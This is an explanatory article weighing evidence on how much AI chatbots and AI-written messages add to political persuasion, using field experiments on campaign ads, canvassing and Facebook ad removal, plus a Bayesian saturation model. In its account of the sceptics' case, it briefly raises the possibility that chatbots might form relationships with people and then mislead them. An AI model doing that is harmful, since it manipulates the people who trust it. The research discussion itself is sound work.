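# How much persuasion AI-generated content adds where people already see more messages than they can absorb

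## What marginal impact and saturation mean

Persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of an AI system to change what people think or do, from advertisements a campaign drafts with a language model to conversations in which a chatbot argues a case. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, and a chatbot is a language model that people can talk to. Much of the research concerns politics, where parties, advocacy groups and governments already compete for the same voters. Social scientists had been measuring political persuasion for decades before chatbots appeared.

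*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, notes that the average persuasive effect of a political campaign in the United States is often zero. Yet *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short typed exchange with a chatbot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. Views of candidates move less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. It is far from clear that conversations that work this well on recruited participants would work on an electorate that already hears more than it can absorb. This is hard to judge partly because the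 campaign figures and the chatbot figures measure different things.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The 13-point result comes from a survey experiment. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign some of them to see a message or hold a conversation, and then question everyone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute to the message any difference that is too large to be due to chance. A field experiment also assigns people at random but delivers the message in ordinary life, through a letter, a knock on the door or an advertisement in a feed, and many of the people assigned to receive it never notice it.

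Field researchers often report an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, including those it never reached. Suppose a campaign sends canvassers to 1,000 voters, 200 of them open the door, and the talk raises support for the candidate by 5 percentage points among those 200. The campaign has gained 10 supporters out of 1,000 voters, so the intent-to-treat effect is 1 percentage point. A survey experiment on the same talk might well find an effect of 5 points.

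A percentage point is the unit for differences between percentages, so a rise from 40% to 42% is two points. Some effects are instead measured in points on an answer scale. Chen and colleagues also averaged answers to three questions about immigration policy, each on a five-point scale, and the chatbot's effect on that index was 0.363 of a scale point. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers are spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD.

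### Marginal impact

The marginal persuasive impact of AI is the change in opinion or behaviour with AI, minus the change that would have happened without it. Without AI, people would still see messages from copywriters, canvassers and film crews, so comparing an AI-generated message with no message doesn't show how much AI has added. If a party replaces a human-made advertisement with an equally good AI-made one, and the same people watch it, the marginal impact is zero, however persuasive the advertisement is. If the party spends the money it saved on more airtime, the extra viewers count towards the marginal impact as a gain in reach.

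Chen and colleagues made this comparison in their experiment. A placebo group watched an unrelated video, and another group watched a three-minute film in which a teacher explains why he supports the tuition policy. The film moved opinion by 0.349 scale points and the chatbot by 0.363, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five weeks later the figures were 0.196 and 0.206. The chatbot's effect looks large compared with the placebo, but it added almost nothing per person compared with the film. The film was a hard test because the researchers chose it for its large effect in earlier work, but in their second experiment ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds also compared well with the chatbot. Most earlier studies of AI conversations had no human comparison, and Chen and colleagues point out that such studies can't show whether chatbots pose a greater risk than human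 campaigners already do.

The right comparison also depends on who is persuading. Without AI, a national party could have hired a film crew, but a small pressure group might have produced nothing, in which case the whole effect of its AI-made advertisement counts as marginal impact.

### A working formula

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises the usual focus on how persuasive a message is per person, because mass impact depends on the size of the audience as well. With time and opposition added, the relation is roughly this:

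**lasting shift = people reached × effect per person reached × persistence − what opponents win back**

Reach is the number of people who see or hear the message. The effect per person reached is the average change among them, compared with similar people who did not receive the message. Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains after days, weeks or months. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot's effect was 0.363 initially and 0.206 after five weeks, so about 57% of it remained. The marginal impact of AI is the difference between the formula's result with AI and its result without AI.

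A hypothetical campaign can either show a film to a million people or invite them to talk to a chatbot. The chatbot has twice the film's effect per person, but only a tenth as many people take part. Half of each effect lasts, and opponents reverse a fifth of what is left.

| | Film | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Effect per person reached | 2 points | 4 points |
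| People who change their minds at first | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Still changed later (persistence 50%) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Won back by opponents | 2,000 | 400 |
| Lasting shift | 8,000 | 1,600 |

A campaign that replaced the film with the chatbot would end up with 6,400 fewer people persuaded. A campaign that ran both would gain 1,600 if the chatbot reached 100,000 people who had not seen the film. To match the film with a tenth of its reach, the chatbot would need an effect of 20 points. But if it could reach the full million with an effect of 4 points, it would double the film's result, which is why so much of the dispute about AI persuasion is about who will ever talk to a chatbot.

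How long a message's effect lasts is hard to measure in a real campaign, because campaigns repeat their messages. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also calculated that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect whether the effect builds up over several exposures.

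### Receiving a message and accepting it

Reach and effect per person correspond to the two steps in an influential model of public opinion by the political scientist John Zaller. His *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) treats opinion change as the reception of a message followed by its acceptance or rejection. The full version is called Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS), because people answering a survey draw on whatever considerations come to mind. According to *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais 2005), reception depends mainly on how closely a person follows politics and how intense the message is, while acceptance depends on whether the message fits the person's values and loyalties. People who follow politics closely are supposed to be better at spotting a misfit.

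If that is right, the voters who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to move away from their own side, while more persuadable voters hear little, so the terms of the formula are not independent. An effect measured on paid participants may not hold for people who would choose to talk politics with a chatbot, and the average effect may change when a campaign widens its audience.

Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. The results supported the reception step, as 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The prediction about resistance failed. Aware voters were no more likely than others to bring their opinion on the agreement into line with their predispositions, perhaps because the campaign was so intense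 that anyone who heard the messages could see how they related to those predispositions. One election is not enough to reject the model, but the claim that people must receive a message before it can persuade them has better support than the claim about who resists.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, later defended the core of the model but conceded that the original book had overstated how far political leaders shape opinion. This concession rested partly on a finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. A 13-point effect on a tuition question is therefore not a 13-point effect on votes. Survey experiments also pay people to sit through the message, which skips the receiving step.

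### Three senses of saturation

Writers who call an information environment saturated may mean any of three conditions, and each works on a different term of the formula.

The simplest kind of saturation is a lack of spare attention. People have only so many hours, and when other things fill them, a new message must displace an old one or go unseen. This reduces the number of people the message reaches, but doesn't necessarily weaken its effect on those who take it in.

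A settled audience is one in which most people already have the relevant information or a firm opinion. Messages have less effect per person in such an audience. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) describes a study of politically engaged people's views on a plan for a publicly funded casino. They had already heard that the casino would bring in money and had come to favour it, so hearing the economic argument again had no effect, and they rejected the argument about addiction and other social harms. A researcher who did not know what they had heard before might have concluded that neither argument ever worked. But settled opinion does not always prevent persuasion. Druckman also cites experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in which messages persuaded people regardless of how important or extreme their attitudes were.

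Opposing messages can also offset each other, when each side persuades some people and the other side wins them back. *Two-sided information flows* (Zaller, 1992) gives the example of the Iran–Contra scandal, which hurt President Reagan's approval ratings. They might have fallen further if Republican senators had not defended him. Opposing messages don't always cancel out, though. Druckman notes that competing arguments can also make people think harder and side with the one they find stronger. Even when the net effect is zero, both sides may be persuading many people, so a party that stopped sending messages would lose support. AI may leave the balance unchanged if both parties use it equally well, but could shift it if only one party has it.

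A presidential race may well be saturated in every sense, while a local ballot measure often is not. Voters are just as busy, so few will read a leaflet about the measure, but those few may know nothing about the issue and hear from nobody else.

### The sceptics' case

The best-known argument that saturation limits the harm comes from *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023). The paper examines the fears that AI will increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader.

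On quantity, they argue that demand limits the consumption of misinformation far more than supply does. Extra supply would matter only if falsehoods were scarce or demand for them went unmet, and they see no evidence of either. Many false stories are already online, but most go unread, and a small group of strongly motivated users does most of the reading. AI does not give people more time to read. Simon and Altay (2025) make the same argument about elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, where they write that voters already face so many messages that one more is "another drop in the ocean". They allow that AI content could matter more in a data void, a search topic with little reliable material, but doubt it would do better there than human-made content.

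They argue that falsehoods rarely need to be well made. Photo-editing software has long made convincing fakes possible, but propagandists still find old pictures with new captions good enough. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the better-made falsehoods. According to a calculation in the 2023 paper, misleading content is so rare compared with reliable news that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance toward misleading content. This calculation compares true and false news, so it has little bearing on a chatbot that argues one side with accurate facts, which can persuade people without misinforming them.

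The sceptics' argument has had to change most on personalisation. In 2023 they could write that language models held no direct information about users. Two years later Simon and Altay acknowledged that ChatGPT and Gemini had begun to remember users' preferences, and that models could guess a person's location or occupation from their writing. They replied that evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive was thin, that voter data is patchy and goes out of date, and that AI makes tailored messages cheaper to write but not to deliver.

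Simon and Altay made other concessions too. *Misinformation reloaded?* had set aside, as entirely speculative, the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, but in 2025 they gave human–AI relationships their own section. They also accept that conversations with language models can change opinions significantly on many topics. However, they deny that such conversations are clearly more persuasive than the best existing messages, and they doubt that people would engage in the same way without being paid. The evidence behind the 2023 argument comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and the paper could not rule out larger harm elsewhere.

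In the most recent statement of the position, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect most people to keep consuming little political news and durable change in public opinion to remain difficult at scale. They think AI will matter most by making production and monitoring easier for actors with few resources, and by letting governments that control its development build their preferred narratives into it.

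The opposing argument also starts from limited attention. People who cannot read everything may let an assistant choose for them, and an assistant they already consult does not have to compete for their attention. Cheap automated accounts can also pose as large numbers of real people, and many convincing fakes can reduce trust in genuine reports. Chen and colleagues found no advantage for chatbots over human campaigners once people were paying attention, but they still expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

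## What large campaign experiments found

Estimating what AI adds to political persuasion requires knowing what campaigns achieve without it. The best evidence comes from experiments inside real campaigns, mostly in the United States. Many of these gave voters one extra contact, such as a letter or a visit. Of two much larger experiments, one varied a group's entire advertising programme and the other removed political ads from people's social media feeds. The measured effects are nearly always small, but the data often can't rule out effects that would matter in a close race.

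### One more contact

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, and concluded that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. The experiments covered letters, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online ads. To include unpublished work, Kalla and Broockman wrote to academic mailing lists and to researchers whose experiments they already knew about. They accepted randomised trials and a few other designs that can identify causal effects. They converted the results to percentage points of vote share and, where they could, used the effect on people the campaign had actually reached. If researchers had picked out a responsive subgroup after the fact, Kalla and Broockman used the average for everybody instead.

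Contact in the last two months before election day had a pooled average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is therefore that a campaign persuades about one voter for every 800 it contacts, and the most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

The interval is narrow largely because of one study. A pooled average gives more weight to precise experiments, and most of the 29 estimates in this one are very noisy. The interval for one canvassing study runs from −60 points to just above zero. By contrast, a campaign mail experiment that Alan Gerber published in 2004 put the effect at 0.01 points, give or take half a point. Under the standard weighting rule, that experiment gets about 70% of the total weight. Without it, the average would be roughly 0.4 points, with an interval from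 about −0.4 to 1.2. There is therefore good evidence that an extra piece of mail does almost nothing, but the evidence on other kinds of campaigning is thinner. Only two of the 29 estimates concern television and two concern online ads, and each of the four is compatible with an effect of more than a point in either direction.

Kalla and Broockman designed their own experiments to improve the evidence on personal contact. They worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. The organisation first recruited voters by post for online surveys on a range of subjects, so that people would be less likely to connect them with the later visit. Canvassers then gave voters who opened the door either a political message or an unrelated one. For the political message, they asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. Only people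 who had opened the door received the follow-up survey, so the comparison gives the effect per person reached.

Across the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the pooled effect was −0.005 SD, with a standard error of 0.020. The standard error measures sampling uncertainty, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. In an evenly divided race, one percentage point equals 0.02 SD, so the estimate is about −0.25 points, with an interval from about −2.2 to 1.7. Doorstep conversations that won over one voter in a hundred could easily have gone undetected. When Kalla and Broockman combined the results for all late personal contact in their own and earlier studies, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The same organisation raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points, so the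 lack of a clear persuasive effect was not simply due to poor canvassing. Persuasion did work in some settings, including primaries and contact long before election day.

In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people, repeating the test every week as the campaign went on. The average effect was small, and effects remained small across different contexts, messages, senders and receivers, including each party's supporters. Because the surveys showed the ads to everyone assigned to see them, voters ignoring campaign messages can't fully explain the small effects.

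Randomised studies of television in real campaigns are rare because, as The New Republic has pointed out, no candidate willingly stops buying airtime to find out whether it works. Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas came close when it let Gerber and other political scientists run a field experiment with its television advertising. According to Kalla and Broockman, the ads raised support by 5.4 points (standard error 1.7) many months before the election, but the gain vanished within a week. Closer to election day, the same advertising had an estimated effect of 1.2 points (standard error 1.8), which is indistinguishable from zero.

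### Eight months of one group's advertising

Campaign professionals have long objected that such experiments test too small a dose. One pollster compared them to feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) quote this objection in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* and tried to address it by testing a whole advertising programme.

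In the eight months before the 2020 presidential election, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Many of the ads were news stories that Acronym paid to promote. It aimed the ads at voters whom statistical models placed between the two candidates, and withheld them from a randomly chosen control group. Aggarwal and colleagues then looked up who had voted and compared the 1.7 million people in the treatment group with the 288,000 in the control group. Ads appeared an average of 754 times in the feed of each voter whom Facebook could match to an account, and Acronym spent about $4.46 on each of these voters.

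Hundreds of ads per person had little or no effect on turnout, which was 54.6% in both groups. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This is an intent-to-treat effect, and Facebook matched only 60% of the treatment group. If the ads did nothing to the unmatched 40%, and the control group saw none of them, the effect on the people they reached lies between about −0.5 and 0.3 points.

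The average effect may combine opposite effects on Biden and Trump supporters. Aggarwal and colleagues divided the voters by a score from 0 to 100 that predicted their support for Trump. The programme raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.2) among voters scoring between 30 and 40, who leaned towards Biden, and lowered it by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among those scoring between 60 and 70, who leaned towards Trump. If the ads had no effect, a gap of at least 0.7 points between the two groups would arise by chance 3 to 4% of the time.

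This is weak evidence. The researchers had planned to compare voters by party registration but lacked that information for 72% of the sample. They switched to the Trump score in December 2020, after seeing early-voting data but before having the final turnout figures. They also compared voters by age, sex, race and how close the state had been in 2016, and found nothing. With that many comparisons, one result just inside the usual 5% threshold isn't surprising.

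Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and confirmed the subgroup estimates. They then tried a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups of people who respond differently. It gave larger subgroup effects and a statistically significant average effect, which the original analysis had not found. Geissler and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the method and saw no reason to doubt the original findings. Their work rules out a coding error, but only another experiment could settle whether the subgroup effect is real, because both analyses used the same 2 million voters and would share any chance pattern in the data.

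*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* corrects five slips in the article on the experiment, none of which changes a conclusion. One was a stray "million" that had made the audience a million times too large. The last correction concerns Acronym's share of the money advertisers spent on federal races on Facebook between February and election day, which was 0.68% of roughly $978 million. The control group saw none of Acronym's ads but lived through the same presidential campaign in the same contested states.

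The experiment measured turnout using public voter files, which record whether a person voted but not for whom. Aggarwal and colleagues state that they could not assess vote choice, but readers often take the turnout figures for votes. Yirka (2023), in *Study of massive 2020 digital ad campaign to impact US presidential race*, reported that 0.4% more people voted for Biden than in the control group, and 0.3% fewer for Trump. If the ads did keep a few Trump leaners at home, those people may have come to think worse of Trump, or they may have liked him as much as before but lost enthusiasm.

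### Taking the ads away

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, studied the combined effect of all political ads on a platform, rather than the effect of a single programme like Acronym's. For the last six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including control groups whose feeds were unchanged. On Facebook, about 8,700 people saw no political ads, and about as many had only some of them removed. Meta paid for the research and its staff took part, but the lead academic authors had final control over the analysis and the text.

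In the Facebook control group, users saw a mean of 23 political ads a week and a median of nine. Campaigns mostly addressed people who already agreed with them. By the broader of two definitions of a presidential ad, 92% of the presidential ads Democrats saw favoured the Democrats, and 66% of those Republicans saw favoured the Republicans. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Only 26% of the presidential ads tried to persuade anyone, while 46% asked for money. A null result from this experiment is therefore weaker evidence that voters are hard to persuade than it would be if more of the ads had tried to persuade them.

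Allcott and colleagues still detected no effect on any of the nine main outcomes they had chosen in advance, after correcting for the number of tests. Their intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 SD on political knowledge, polarisation, political participation and belief in the legitimacy of the election, and larger than 0.024 SD on opinions of Trump.

In their article, Allcott and colleagues give the limits for turnout and voting as 0.0069 and 0.027 "percentage points", but these figures are proportions, so the limits are 0.69 and 2.7 percentage points. Elsewhere in the article, they correctly convert a figure of 0.0049 for donations into 0.49 points. Their estimate that $1,000 of advertising brought out at most 8.7 extra voters also follows only if the turnout figures are proportions. And they explain in the preprint that they chose the Facebook sample to detect a turnout effect of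 1.5 points, which is over 200 times as large as 0.0069 of a point. They also checked official voting records, which gave a wider interval than the 0.69-point limit suggests. Among Facebook users who leaned towards a party, the ads may have lowered turnout by up to 3.2 points or raised it by up to 1.3.

The vote measure counts a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0, so a 2.7-point change is a change in the margin between the candidates. It would take 1.35% of people switching sides to produce that change, which would be enough to decide many close states.

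The overall figure also combines the effects of two opposing campaigns. If Democratic ads helped Biden among Democrats and Republican ads helped Trump among Republicans, removing both could leave the totals almost unchanged. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on each party's supporters separately and combined the two. In the combined estimate, seeing the ads rather than none raised a party's margin among its own supporters by 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. The ads may have had no effect, or they may have helped each side quite a lot, with the gains offsetting each other. An election where gains offset each other in this way is saturated in one sense of the term.

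A second group on Facebook lost only list-targeted ads. Advertisers aim these at people on their own lists of names, people who visited a website, or people similar to those on the list. Such ads made up 62% of all political ads and between 73% and 90% of presidential ones, depending on the definition. Removing them cut the average user's political ads from 23 to 10 a week, and Trump's margin in this group rose by 2.7 points. The increase is statistically significant on its own (P = 0.0069), but not after correction for the number of tests.

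Allcott and colleagues regard this result as a fluke, for persuasive reasons. Removing all political ads, including list-targeted ones, had no such effect. The change in votes came mainly from people who would have seen few political ads anyway, and opinions of Trump did not change correspondingly. The experiment offers no good evidence that list targeting made these ads powerful. It also didn't test messages written for individuals, since list targeting determines who receives an ad, not what it contains.

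The study has limits that a larger sample would not remove. About half a percent of the Facebook users who saw the invitation ended up in the experiment or a related study. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble all users in party, education and other known characteristics, but people who agree to let researchers alter their feeds may differ in ways no one recorded. The experiment also began in late September, when most voters had already heard months of argument about both candidates.

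### What a vote costs

Campaigns care more about what they get for their money than about whether an effect differs from zero. Allcott and colleagues put the price of the ads at $25.10 per thousand impressions. Over six weeks, the average partisan saw 55 more presidential ads for their own side than for the other, and those extra ads cost about $1.39. Dividing the 2.0-point effect by this cost gives 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −1 to 30. A net vote is a gain of one in the margin, so a voter who switches sides counts as two. With the narrower definition of a presidential ad, the estimate is 37 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −3 to 77.

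For comparison, they cite a study by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti, who compared neighbouring counties that saw different amounts of televised campaign advertising because they were in different television markets. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated that this advertising gained one vote per $170, or about six per $1,000. So although the experiment detected no effect, the Facebook ads could have gained votes more cheaply than television did, or gained none.

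Other experiments with online ads are even less precise. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, did measure votes. They randomly assigned Florida ZIP codes to receive Democratic ads on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 midterm elections and compared precinct results. Users saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, and the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was very small, but the uncertainty is huge. Allcott and colleagues convert this and other experiments to net votes per thousand impressions, and the intervals below come from their estimates and standard errors.

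| Election | Net votes per 1,000 impressions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 (broader definition) | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.75 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
| Florida, US House, 2018 | −0.38 | −16 to 15 |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23 | −5 to 51 |

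Every interval includes zero. Four of the six estimates lie between about a third of a vote and one vote per thousand impressions. If those four are roughly right, a campaign would need more than a thousand impressions to gain one net vote, and only a very large experiment could detect the gain. The Mexican ads, which informed voters about how their local government had performed, may have worked much better, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

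### Small effects and close elections

Whether an effect this small matters depends on the election. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes, about 0.3 percentage points. If 5,229 Biden voters had switched to Trump, Trump would have carried the state. Persuading that many would take more than 4 million contacts at Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one voter per 800 contacts, and only about 3.4 million people voted there. At their optimistic limit of one in 175, it would take about 915,000 contacts, which a well-funded campaign could manage. The research is consistent with both rates, so it doesn't show that campaign contact never decides an election.

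Television advertising prices also suggest that small effects could decide a close race. At $170 a vote, 10,457 votes would cost about $1.8 million, and American campaigns spent $1.6 billion on digital advertising alone in 2020. This estimate is too simple, because it assumes that later votes cost no more than the first and that the other party doesn't respond. Still, it helps to explain why campaigns buy advertising whose effects researchers can barely detect. Coppock, whose 59 experiments are among the best evidence that ads do little, also concluded in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University news release, that effects of this size could decide a close race. Few races are that close, though, and it is hard to know in advance which will be.

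A campaign could also persuade people even if each of its ads has too small an effect to detect. Suppose each ad moves 0.05% of the people who see it. An experiment with a margin of error of half a percentage point would not detect that, but twenty such ads would together move 1% if their effects added up. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge this limitation of their own result, since most of the experiments they pooled tested a single contact. Nobody knows how far effects do add up, and Baum and colleagues calculated that measuring this would take an unrealistically large experiment.

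The two large social media experiments only partly fill this gap. Acronym's programme involved far more than a single contact, but the experiment measured turnout rather than persuasion. Allcott and colleagues removed all political ads from a platform and asked participants about their votes, but the participants could still see political ads on television, get campaign mail and follow the news. No one has randomly assigned voters to experience an election in which one of the parties doesn't campaign.

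### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments tested AI. People wrote the ads and the canvassers' scripts, and all the elections took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The results describe only the outcome without AI, and calculating the marginal persuasive impact also requires the outcome with AI.

What these experiments imply about AI depends on how a campaign uses it. If a language model writes the same kinds of messages for the same people, AI would probably add little, because the existing effect is very small. A message twice as persuasive as the average contact in Kalla and Broockman's analysis would have an effect of 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.13, so AI would add about one persuaded voter for every 800 contacts. Cheaper writing would make little difference, since delivery would cost as much as before. For a larger gain, a campaign would need messages many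 times as persuasive as today's, or a way to reach people whom campaigns do not reach now.

The experiments are a weaker guide to conversations with chatbots. The closest parallel they tested is doorstep canvassing, in which canvassers asked voters what they cared about and based their arguments on the answers. Near a general election this did not measurably change votes, which is a reason to doubt that conversation is enough to move voters who have heard both sides for months. But the canvassers worked from a script and couldn't produce facts on demand to answer any objection. The interval around their result also includes effects of more than a percentage point.

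The two results can both be correct, because the studies also measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues found a 13-point shift on a single policy, whereas Kalla and Broockman measured support, in the last weeks of a general election, for candidates whose party the voters knew.

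## Why messages move people less where information is plentiful

Campaign messages persuade voters least in general elections, the elections they hear most about, but the amount of information may not be the cause. Voters can also go by party labels there, and loyal partisans may ignore even the first message they see. If messages fail because voters already know a lot, AI can still move them with an unusually informative message, or with an ordinary one about something they don't know. If messages fail because voters are loyal to a party, better arguments from AI will make little difference.

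### A simple model

In a Bayesian model, people combine each new piece of evidence with what they already know, weighting it by how informative it is. Suppose all messages are equally informative, and a voter's opinion before seeing any of them counts as much as one message. The voter's opinion is then the average of that prior opinion and every message so far. The first message gets a weight of 1/2 when it arrives, the second 1/3 and the hundredth 1/101.

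The shift in opinion is this weight multiplied by the distance between the voter's current opinion and the one the message supports. If a voter rates a candidate at 50 out of 100 and the first message supports a rating of 70, the rating rises to 60. If the rating is still 50 after 99 messages, another message supporting 70 raises it by only 0.2 points.

Some messages are better than others. One that contains as much information as ten ordinary messages counts ten times in the average, which gives these weights:

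| | Ordinary message | Message ten times as informative | Gain from the better message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives first | 1/2 = 50% | 10/11 = 91% | 41 points |
| Arrives after 99 ordinary messages | 1/101 = 1% | 10/110 = 9% | 8 points |

When an audience already has most of the relevant information, the gain from using a better message is about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The better message still moves a well-informed voter about nine times as far as an ordinary message does.

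In this model, a single message can have a tiny effect even when a whole campaign has a large one. Suppose two parties each send a voter 50 messages. The first party's messages support a rating of 70 and the second's support a rating of 30, so the voter ends up at 50. If the first party withholds one message, the rating falls by 0.2, but if it sends none, the rating falls to about 30. Most of the experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled tested a single contact, so they can't measure a whole campaign's effect.

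The model assumes messages are independent. If 99 news stories repeat one press release, together they contain only one message's worth of information, and an independent message that follows them gets a weight of 1/3. Voters can therefore know much less than the volume of news suggests. But people may not notice the common origin, and if they count each story as fresh evidence, repetition will move them further than it should.

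The model also assumes that voters trust the source. A campaign would praise even a bad candidate, so its praise is weak evidence, and a sceptical voter may give even the first message almost no weight. The model also assumes that people read without bias, but a partisan who dismisses unwelcome messages will give them no weight however many other messages are circulating. If either assumption fails, messages can have small effects even where voters are not saturated with information.

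### Biden and Trump in 2020

Campaign contact in general elections could have a near-zero average effect because voters already know about the candidates or because they are loyal to a party. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tried to distinguish between these explanations with four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters began that campaign knowing less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been in the news daily for four years. If prior knowledge limits persuasion, messages about Biden should have persuaded voters more than messages about Trump. If party loyalty limits it, messages about either man should have had little effect, except perhaps to bring wavering partisans back to their own side.

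In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, Grossmann (2022) interviewed Joshua Kalla about an experiment in which participants read a message for or against Biden or Trump, or no message, and then said how they would vote. Messages about Biden moved the margin between the candidates by about 4 points, compared with about 1.5 points for messages about Trump. Both praise and criticism had more effect when they were about Biden. If the messages were equally informative and argued for equally large shifts, that ratio would mean that voters already had about 2.7 times as much information about Trump as about Biden.

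Praise of Biden also won over some Republicans, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that loyal voters reject what they don't want to hear. Criticism of Trump on a particular subject lowered people's ratings of him on that subject but barely changed their overall view of him. They seem to have believed the criticism but known too much else about him for it to matter.

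Specific messages worked better than vague ones. The most persuasive message in favour of Biden described how he had helped to contain Ebola as vice-president and what he proposed to do about the coronavirus. Kalla told Grossmann that many real Democratic messages had attacked Trump without naming anything he had done, for example by calling him bad for democracy. Some campaign messages may therefore fail because they contain little information, regardless of how much voters already know.

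The comparison between Trump and Biden can't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because Trump was better known but also aroused stronger feelings, and people can hold firm opinions with very little information. Researchers can't randomly decide which presidential candidate is famous, but they could teach a random half of voters about an obscure candidate and, weeks later, send everyone the same new message. If prior knowledge limits persuasion, the message should change the untaught half's views more. Kalla also warned against expecting 4-point shifts in a real campaign, because the surveys asked about voting immediately after people had read the message.

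### Where campaigns do persuade

Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party. Six weeks before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, canvassers from Working America raised support for its endorsed candidate by about 11 percentage points. In the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still 9 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Working America's canvassing had no measurable average effect in its experiments near the 2016 general election.

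In North Carolina in 2016, the canvassers also left leaflets about two other races. The leaflets raised support by about 4 points in the race for governor, which had party labels, and by about 9 points in a state Supreme Court race, which had none. Only the second effect is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ. Some people may also have answered the survey with the leaflet in front of them.

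Kalla and Broockman considered whether campaign messages have small effects in general elections because voters already receive so many, so that one more piece of mail might not sway someone who has had a hundred. They doubted this because most of the voters in their canvassing experiments had received no other persuasive visit, and because persuasion worked in primaries that were just as competitive. They also found little persuasion in one-sided general elections, where voters hear from campaigns much less.

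These are good reasons to think that voters have not simply had too many contacts. They are weaker evidence that voters still lack information, because a party label is itself informative. Suppose that knowing a candidate's party is worth 50 ordinary messages (an invented figure, as nobody has measured the real one). In a general election with no advertising at all, the first message then gets a weight of only 1/52. In a primary without party labels, a voter who has already received 20 messages gives the next one a weight of 1/22. A new message can therefore persuade more in a crowded primary than in a general election with no other advertising. Kalla told Grossmann that labels probably become more informative as each party becomes more uniform.

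Persuasion near a general election also seems possible when a candidate has taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign can find the voters who object to it. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group that surveyed voters to find those who shared its views. Many did not know that the Republican senator often voted against abortion rights. The group told them by mail, which corrected their beliefs and reduced his support by an estimated 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). In the model's terms, the mail contained information that readers lacked and cared about. Few campaigns can copy this method, because most voters don't answer surveys.

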